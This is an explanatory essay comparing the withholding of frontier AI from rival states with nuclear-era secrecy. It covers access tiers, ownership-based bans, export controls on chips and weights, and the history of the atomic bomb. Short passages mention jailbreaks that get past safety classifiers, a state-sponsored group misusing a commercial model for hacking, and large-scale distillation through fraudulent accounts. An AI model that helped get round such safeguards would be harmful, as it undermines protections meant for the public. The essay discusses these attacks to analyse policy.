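# Withholding Frontier AI from Adversaries: Arms-Race Reasoning and the Nuclear Comparison

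## What is withheld, from whom, and what makes a race an arms race

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable AI model it had built, but released it only to selected organisations, on terms that confine its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the main reason for the restriction was that the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders.

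Withholding means deliberately keeping a model, or part of what it can do, from some of its potential users. AI companies and the US government increasingly do this with rival states in mind, especially China. They often defend it with reasoning from the nuclear arms race, when the United States tried to keep the secrets of the atomic bomb to itself. They mostly withhold frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the means of making them. These models are dual-use, meaning the same skill can serve civilian or military ends, or defence or attack. Most of the dispute is therefore about who gets access and on what terms.

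### What a holder can keep back

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. Some developers publish the weights, making an open-weight model that anyone may download. The developer can never recall those copies, and it could not recall a closed model's weights if they were stolen. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, criticizes Chinese developers for this danger.

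The US government briefly had an export control on the weights of some AI models. An export control is a law that requires government permission before goods, software or know-how reach foreign people or places. In January 2025 the BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, added the weights of certain advanced closed models to its list of controlled items. The bureau later announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records that it formally removed the entry on weights in November 2026.

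Most customers never hold a model's weights. They send requests to a company's servers, so the company can cut them off at any moment. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner at home as a "deemed export", and the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that this could apply to a company whose foreign employees use such a model only indirectly, through internal tools. Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.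 Access through a company's servers is easier to withdraw than almost anything else a holder can give away, though customers keep the answers they have already received.

A company can also serve a model but withhold some of its abilities by using classifiers, programs that monitor requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the page for the programme through which the company shared Mythos Preview. It describes three tiers of access, introduced in October 2026, that loosen this blocking for qualifying security professionals. The company can easily tighten the blocking again, but its main weakness is jailbreaks, which are methods of getting round the safeguards. In its June statement, Anthropic conceded that probably no provider can prevent every jailbreak at present.

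Research methods are harder to withhold, because selling a product reveals part of how it works. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first model to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI disclosed little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, which OpenAI could not make secret again, and they redirected their efforts toward it. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some secrets last. Leads in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chips, have lasted decades because they depend on factories and unwritten manufacturing skill.

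The United States also withholds compute, meaning the advanced chips, and the processing they supply, that developers use to train and run models. Customs officers can stop chips at the border, but a chip that reaches another country tends to stay there. Anthropic cites a case in which US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Rented compute is easier to withdraw because the provider can cut it off. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that for years the bureau did not treat renting out processing power as an export, because nothing crossed a border. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reversed this for AI chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters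 in China and certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can need fresh authorisation if their use changes. This gives the United States legal control over hardware that others own and house, though the control's effectiveness depends on inspection.

### Misuse, use by a rival, and copying

People who defend withholding tend to give several reasons together. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that such abilities would soon reach actors with no commitment to using them safely. On the same page, it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead in AI technology". A company could hold either view without the other, and the two call for different restrictions.

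One aim of withholding a model is to prevent misuse by anyone. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the technology for disinformation, a concern that did not depend on any rival state. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats that release as the precedent for today's tiers. A restriction with this aim should be based on what is requested, so it should block requests for a working cyberweapon from everyone except people whose work requires one.

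A misuse filter cannot by itself keep a rival state from using a model, because it would not catch a defence ministry's requests for help with logistics or ordinary programming. The only reason to refuse such requests is the user's identity, so the restriction has to sort users by nationality, location or ownership, as the June directive did. It also has to deal with users who disguise themselves. According to Anthropic, whose account RUSI repeats, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets in late 2025.

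Copying a model requires no dangerous requests, and each customer involved can look ordinary. The usual method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies call it a "distillation attack" when a competitor does it on a large scale against their terms. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's figures, which put campaigns by three Chinese companies at more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach unaided. The copying is visible in the pattern across accounts, so defending against it means linking accounts, checking who pays for them, and limiting volume.

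The June directive shows how a restriction can fail to match its aim. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. If so, the government tried to prevent misuse by barring foreigners. A criminal in Ohio could use the same jailbreak and would have kept access, while the bar locked out foreign engineers at the company that had to fix the flaw. As RUSI points out, the directive also showed allied countries that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

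The aims can conflict. Someone worried mainly about misuse has reason to give a model that finds software flaws to foreign maintainers of widely used software, since everyone who uses the software benefits from their fixes. But anyone trying to deny a rival state every advantage may want to withhold the model from them.

### Three kinds of race

"Race" is a loose word for what the United States and China are doing, and how much a delay is worth depends on what kind of race it is. Scholars of war use "arms race" more strictly. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast in two or more states at once. The rivalry itself must drive the growth, and the states must be roughly comparable in strength, with closely entangled foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent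 a year after inflation, and growth in arms races above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. The classic cases are the Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914 and the US-Soviet nuclear build-up. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most look for some kind of rapid military build-up.

Scharre found that AI did not meet that test. One estimate for 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is old, and the mood has changed. The Kroc Institute at Notre Dame recounts that in January 2026 the US Secretary of War announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". Whether spending now meets Wallace's threshold has to be calculated from military spending figures, not inferred from either side's slogans or from the far larger private investment in AI, most of which does not go into weapons.

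A technology race is a contest to adopt a broadly useful technology across an economy. It can matter more than an arms race. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. Scharre thinks AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, and that its largest effects on national power may come through productivity.

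Companies, meanwhile, are in a commercial race. CEPA, a Washington think tank, observes that profit drives them and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of who is ahead. A lead in this race can vanish quickly. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading laboratories change places in performance rankings from month to month, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would lock customers in.

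Opponents in this debate agree that none of these contests has an obvious finish line. Anthropic, which wants the United States to extend its lead, cautions that "race" wrongly suggests a moment of final victory. Arbel and Tokson, who think the lead is worth far less, argue that the only lasting way to "win" a military race would be to use a temporary advantage to disable the other side permanently, by conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. A commercial rival delayed by six months loses six months of sales. In an arms race, the same delay might decide nearly everything or very little, depending on what the leader can do, and is willing to do, in that time.

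### The security dilemma

Scharre prefers to describe military competition in AI as a security dilemma. In the standard account, which Robert Jervis gave in 1978, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Charles Glaser later pointed out that this is not obviously bad, since making an aggressor less secure may deter it. The problem arises when the other state responds and both end up spending more for the same safety or less.

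Suppose two states, A and B, each choose between holding back on a powerful AI system and racing to build it. The numbers run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's result first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too (4 against 3). If A expects B to race, A does better by racing (2 against 1). B reasons in the same way, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. If the numbers are treated as amounts, we can calculate how much trust A needs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only when *p* is above one half, so a race can start even if neither state wants one.

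Withholding can backfire. A may cut off B's supply of chips purely as a precaution, and B may take the cut as a sign that A is racing. B then races, and A takes that as proof of B's hostile intent. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race can start this cycle by itself, because each side treats the other's new investment as evidence of hostile intent.

This result depends heavily on the 3, the value of racing while the other side holds back. If whoever gets advanced AI alone can dominate everyone else, that value might be 5 instead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 1 + 3*p* from holding back, whatever A believes about B. Both states race, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance doesn't help and only a change to the payoffs does, such as an agreement with penalties or a credible threat.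 Much of the disagreement over AI and national power is implicitly about whether that number is a 3 or a 5.

The table also treats each country as a single player, although several competing companies are building AI in each. It assumes that the two countries start level and choose once, at the same time, with no way to check on each other. In reality, the United States is ahead, and both sides can watch and adjust. The table also assumes that both want only security. If B wants conquest, Glaser's caveat applies and A's restraint may achieve nothing. Finally, the table leaves out the possibility that the system escapes its builders' control, which would make racing worse for everyone, including the winner.

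### The argument for withholding

Stripped of rhetoric, the case for keeping frontier AI from a rival state has four premises.

1. Advanced AI will soon decide the balance of power between states.
2. An adversary that had it would use it badly.
3. Withholding models, chips and know-how delays the adversary.
4. The delay is worth what it costs.

If all four claims are true, those who can withhold should do so. Anthropic defends each claim in its paper, while *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, accuses the company of accepting them on faith. But the claims are separate, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

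The claim about the balance of power is a forecast. Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028. Assessing the forecast means asking whether AI is enough like a nuclear weapon for the forecast to make sense, and whether the developers making the forecast act as if they believe it.

The claim that an adversary would use AI badly rests partly on documented conduct. Anthropic cites the Chinese state's surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang and the Chinese army's use of commercial AI models. But "adversary" is a label chosen by the party withholding the AI. *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), by the chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP, uses "our foremost enemy" instead. The argument for withholding also depends on the holder behaving better than the rival would, which raises the question of whether a company, a government, or as many people as possible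 should control such a system.

How far withholding delays a rival is the easiest of the four to measure. Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and thinks stricter controls could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. Arbel and Tokson put the time from o1 to R1 at four months, which suggests that rivals can match some advances much faster. Each kind of restriction needs its own estimate, because a chip ban and a ban on accounts may delay a rival by different numbers of months.

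Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the leader does with the time. Anthropic holds that a close race would push companies to skip safety measures and that a comfortable lead relieves this pressure, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the pursuit of the lead itself rewards haste. The drawbacks also include lost customers, allies turning to open-weight or home-grown models, and the rival's response.

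Delaying a rival by a year or two helps only if AI decides the balance of power within that time, or if the leader can keep renewing the delay. If the decisive moment is ten years off, a single delay won in 2026 will have run out long before. The more firmly a rival believes that AI will be decisive, the more it will spend to catch up, so the delay is harder to sustain when the rival shares the belief that makes withholding seem urgent.

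## How nuclear secrets were withheld, and what it achieved

Rival states came to share the belief that the atomic bomb would be decisive, so nuclear history is a fair test of how long a delay lasts under those conditions. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In the decade around those dates, physicists and governments held back papers, hid laboratories, bought up uranium ore, stopped sharing research with an ally, and offered to hand control of the technology to an international agency. Some of these measures worked, though often not the ones that later writers have praised.

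### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. Neutrons are uncharged particles in the nuclei of atoms. If one neutron struck a nucleus and released two more, those two could strike other nuclei, and the reaction would double at every step. Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this, but he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard's British colleagues thought the reaction unworkable and suspected him of wanting money. Their doubts were partly reasonable. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with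 Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary" because no experiment at the time supported his speculations.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, saw at once that fission might produce the chain reaction he had envisioned. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

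Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look just possible. On the day they finished writing up their experiments, German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority, who favored secrecy, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay publishing the papers.

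Szilard and his friends then proposed a pact by telegram. Physicists would still send papers to the journals, which would record who had discovered what but not print the papers. Manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret, but went along.

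Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to withhold their results. They disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing both the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the key result. As far as they could tell, the request came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr, but when Fermi wrote to Joliot in February, he did not mention secrecy.

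On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). German scientists wrote to their government about uranium, a British physicist warned his own government, and within a week German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. The pact might have delayed these responses, but probably not for long. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of learning about fission. Germany had physicists who could do the same, and nobody had asked them to join the pact.

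### What the journals kept back

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Those in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government to step in, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Some physicists were already withholding results. Szilard had held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and his department head asked him to keep the figure secret. Fermi had lost his temper when Szilard suggested the same thing earlier. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that he had described the easier route to a bomb.

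In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had missed the connection with fission, published the first step of Turner's process. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send him potentially sensitive papers before printing them. The arrangement was voluntary, and Breit expected to publish the papers eventually under their original dates so that authors would keep their credit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official 1945 account, judges the arrangement very successful in preventing publication. Wellerstein traces the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, directly back to it. Most of those who set up the early system expected it to be temporary.

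Preventing publication does not necessarily delay a rival. The usual evidence that it did is Fermi's carbon figure. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. German physicists tested graphite in January 1941, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Ord also gives Szilard's secrecy much of the credit for the delay.

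Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make that story much harder to believe. They recalculated the German experiment with modern data. For the purest graphite German industry made in quantity, the Germans had measured a neutron absorption of 9.2 millibarns, and the corrected value is about 7.7. The corrected values for American graphites are lower, and therefore better, at 4.1 to 5.5. The German graphite really was worse because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and a reactor made from it would have been impractically large.

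The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, at an oil company in Pennsylvania. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and was desperately short of coke for steel. In a February 1942 review, the German army recognised the boron problem and judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The Germans could have learned from Fermi's number that pure graphite worked, but they would still have had none. In any case, Ord notes that Soviet physicists had published an accurate assessment of graphite in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

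German physicists worked out Turner's idea, the plutonium route, for themselves in July 1940, about two months after he agreed to delay his paper. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Withholding the paper therefore did almost nothing to slow Germany, the rival Szilard feared, but it may have delayed the Soviet Union, which he was hardly thinking about, by years. Even that is uncertain, since the Soviets overlooked the published Berkeley paper for three years and might have overlooked Turner's as well.

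Grace's study of Szilard, summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. It adds that this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### The race against Germany

The physicists who called for a bomb did so mainly because they feared Germany would build one. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. The estimate was too low, but it made the project look feasible for the first time. They warned the British government that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that the best reply was to threaten to use a similar bomb in return. They wrote that Britain should start work at once, even if it never meant to attack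 anyone with the bomb.

America moved slowly at first. Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, which Szilard drafted, led to a small committee and a few thousand dollars for materials. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have been built at about the same time without the letter. He gives more weight to a British report of 1941, which persuaded leading American scientists that a bomb was practical. The all-out effort began in September 1942. By the end of the war the programme had spent $1.83 billion, about 0.75 per cent of one year's national output, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people.

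The German army stopped trying to build a nuclear weapon in time for the war about seven months before the United States began its sprint in September 1942. The army's offensive had stalled outside Moscow in December 1941, and it decided that it could justify uranium research only if an application was certain in the foreseeable future. After the February 1942 review, it passed the work to the civilian education ministry. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies spied so little on the German programme when they went to such lengths to sabotage its heavy water.

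A scientific intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 it captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. In April 1945 the mission reached the last German reactor, in a cave in the village of Haigerloch. The reactor held 664 cubes of uranium and would have needed at least 1,500 to sustain a chain reaction, which Fermi had achieved in Chicago in December 1942. The Germans had built no industrial plant to make the explosive for a bomb.

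Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. He left at the end of 1944 after learning that the Germans had abandoned their effort to build one. Accounts usually describe him as the only scientist to leave for that reason. CERN Courier reports that few people in the laboratory questioned whether to carry on, although they knew that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

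Some who stayed tried to influence how the bomb would be used. Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago worked on the Franck Report of June 1945, which called for a demonstration before any attack, but a panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi rejected it, according to the Nuclear Museum. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it a chance to accept them. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, opposed the petition, and it never reached the president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later fired many of the signatories.

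By then the project had other purposes, such as ending the war without invading Japan and impressing the Soviet Union. Money was also a factor, and Szilard recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

### Denying the bomb to Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain had helped to start the project and expected to share in the results. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised not to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing its secrets. British scientists moved to Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat.

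The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended nuclear sharing with Britain, despite American promises to continue it. The act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the design of weapons and the production of their explosive material, and barred the government from sharing it with any foreign country. Most of the senators who drafted the act did not know about the promises to Britain, because those were secret.

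The act also created the rule that nuclear weapons information is "born secret". Ordinary information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that information about weapons design is classified by default. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home, using only library books, would have produced a government secret.

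The United States and Britain also tried to control materials. By the end of the war they held about 90 per cent of the world's supply of high-grade uranium ore. This hurt the Soviets badly, and in 1945 both sides raced to seize German stocks. The head of the Soviet programme estimated that the uranium the Soviets found in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. But lower-grade ore is common, so the monopoly could not have lasted long.

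Soviet spies began receiving information about the bomb in September 1941, when a British official gave them a summary of the report that later prompted the Americans to act. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, and they learned from stolen information in 1943 that it did not. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945. According to one Soviet account, the spies obtained about 10,000 typed pages in all.

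Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes gives the higher figure, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. In August 1945 the Americans themselves published a good deal in the Smyth Report, to make clear what had to stay secret. A sentence about a reactor problem slipped into the first version. Censors removed it from the second, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the problem was important.

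If the estimate is right, perfect security against spies would have stretched the American monopoly from four years to five or six. The British case suggests that knowledge was not the main constraint. Several British scientists came home from Los Alamos with first-hand knowledge of the design, yet Britain tested its first bomb only in October 1952, more than seven years after the Americans. Britain was nearly bankrupt and did not formally decide to build a bomb until January 1947, whereas the Soviet Union made it a top priority straight after Hiroshima.

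Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers give these delays, in years after the first American test of each kind.

| | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb (US 1945) | 4 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| Fusion bomb (US 1952) | 1 | 5 | 16 | 15 |

A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true fusion bomb in 1955, three years after the United States. It had tested an earlier device in 1953, but that drew most of its energy from fission. Counting from either test, the four-year American lead in fission bombs did not become a longer lead in fusion bombs. The United States resumed sharing weapons information with Britain in 1958, the year after Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb.

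### Why the Baruch Plan failed and a later treaty succeeded

Some officials had expected the monopoly to be short. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, told Truman in September 1945 that the real secret lay in construction details and manufacturing processes. He said America could not hide the underlying science from Russia without hiding it from most American scientists too. He warned of a secret arms race and recommended international collaboration.

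The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped to write, set out the American proposal in March 1946. According to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the report concluded that inspections alone would not be enough and proposed that an international authority take over all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments that no country could veto. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

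Neither side could safely accept the sequence of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its ore while America still had bombs. If the deal then collapsed, America would have kept its weapons and learned where Soviet industry was located. Under Gromyko's plan, America would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a Soviet bomb program, which was already under way.

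Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these negotiations from 1944 to 1951. They find that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's survival, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical. According to Hatz's (2025) review of the nuclear comparison, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, they blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, domestic manoeuvring and excessive secrecy. In their account, secrecy does harm by shutting out people who might have improved a policy and by damaging the trust that an agreement needs. The broken promises to Britain are a good example of people being shut out.

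The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which followed in 1957, was much weaker, but it gave later negotiators an inspectorate to build on.

The Nonproliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, required less than the agreement proposed in 1946. The five states that had already tested bombs could keep them, but they promised not to help others get them and to negotiate towards disarmament. Other states that joined gave up the option of building a bomb and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would stay unarmed too. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that such a treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other (mutual assured destruction) and shared an interest in stopping other states from getting the bomb.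 The treaty preserved a balance that both superpowers could accept, rather than the American monopoly that the 1946 agreement would have preserved.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has held fairly well. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Many states without the bomb resent that the treaty's nuclear-armed members have largely not kept their side of the bargain, which was to pursue disarmament.

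### How much the withholding was worth

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets was simply that a bomb could be built. Until governments knew this, they risked spending a fortune on a bomb and getting nothing. The United States revealed the secret by using the weapon, and no security system could have prevented that. Design ideas stayed secret longer, but he estimates that they leaked within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough, even from wartime laboratories. He infers that AI developers cannot leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because a rival would be too close behind. He cautions that only the Soviets spied this well, and they could draw on committed communists in Western universities and laboratories, so a state without such sympathisers might do worse.

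Materials were harder to get than ideas. Problems with graphite, rather than physics, stopped the Germans, and a shortage of ore held the Soviets back even after they had the designs. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, most of them built to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, took 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The difficulty of getting materials also made the later treaty easier to police. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, power stations typically use a few per cent, and weapons usually need around 90. The essay *Governability-by-design* points out that the gap between power-station and weapons uranium gives inspectors a clear marker of military intent, which the bomb's designers probably never foresaw.

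But the barrier depended partly on which machines people had managed to build. Wartime teams gave up on centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it as a gas. After the war, small groups in the Soviet Union and America built working centrifuges that were about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives.

Ord considers the race with Germany reasonable given what people knew. Germany had started early and had the industry, and it would have been a catastrophe if Hitler had the only bomb. These reasons justify starting in 1940 or 1942 much better than they justify going so long without checking Germany's progress. By the end of 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was not close to a bomb, but almost nobody acted on it. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail. The work done to beat Germany also gave the Soviet Union much of what it needed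 to build its own bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design that Fuchs had passed on.

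## How AI companies keep their strongest models from adversaries

AI companies began with informal restraint, like the physicists who sent their papers to Gregory Breit in 1940. In 2019, OpenAI could withhold a model by not posting its file online. By December 2026, customers had to pass checks on identity, ownership and professional record to use all the capabilities of Anthropic's models.

GPT-2 could continue an opening line with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to spread disinformation, so in February 2019 the company released only a version with about a twelfth of the full model's 1.5 billion weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By August, two recent Brown University graduates had released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI reported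 in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the caution worked or because GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### Blocking a country, then its companies

OpenAI never offered its services in mainland China, but developers there used them through intermediaries. In June 2024 it warned these developers by email that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. It said only that it was taking further steps against use from places it did not serve, and gave no security argument. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered the developers deals to switch. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, said that nothing would change for its customers in China.

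If a block is based only on location, a company in Shanghai can still get access through its Singapore office. Anthropic's terms barred use from China and certain other places, but companies from those places kept buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the bar to any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a barred jurisdiction, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

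The main argument for the rule is that selling to a company under Chinese control risks supplying the Chinese state, because the company may be legally required to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. Anthropic argues that such a company will find it hard to refuse, whatever its managers want and wherever its offices are. The usual example of such a requirement is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations to support intelligence work.

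The argument doesn't require evidence that a particular customer has done anything wrong, so it applies to a Chinese-owned hotel chain as much as to a chip designer, and neither can gain an exemption through good conduct. Other countries can also apply it to American suppliers. A European ministry that depends on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, has to consider that Anthropic cut off customers when the US government ordered it to bar foreigners in June 2026. Defenders of the rule can reply that American companies can fight such orders in independent courts. That is a real difference, but it helps little if a customer needs the model before a court rules.

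Anthropic also worried that Chinese-controlled companies would distil Claude and then compete around the world with American and allied firms, which is a commercial worry as well as a security one. A 50 per cent ownership threshold is easy to state and fairly easy to check in company registers, but a company with a 49 per cent Chinese shareholder passes unless Anthropic can find some other sign of control.

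### Project Glasswing

The ownership rule covered every Claude model, including ordinary ones. In April 2026 Anthropic went further and withheld Mythos Preview from almost everyone.

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its general skill at programming and reasoning. Anthropic reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software. Automated tests had run that line five million times without catching the flaw.

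An attacker also needs an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and Mythos Preview improved most over earlier models at writing these. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed those flaws, and the test involved only that component, without the browser's other defences.

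These figures come from the company itself, which had an obvious interest in them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He looked up the OpenBSD repair and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of the Linux operating system, who said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. But those reports came from AI tools of all kinds, so they are better evidence for Anthropic's account of where the technology was heading than for any claim about Mythos in particular.

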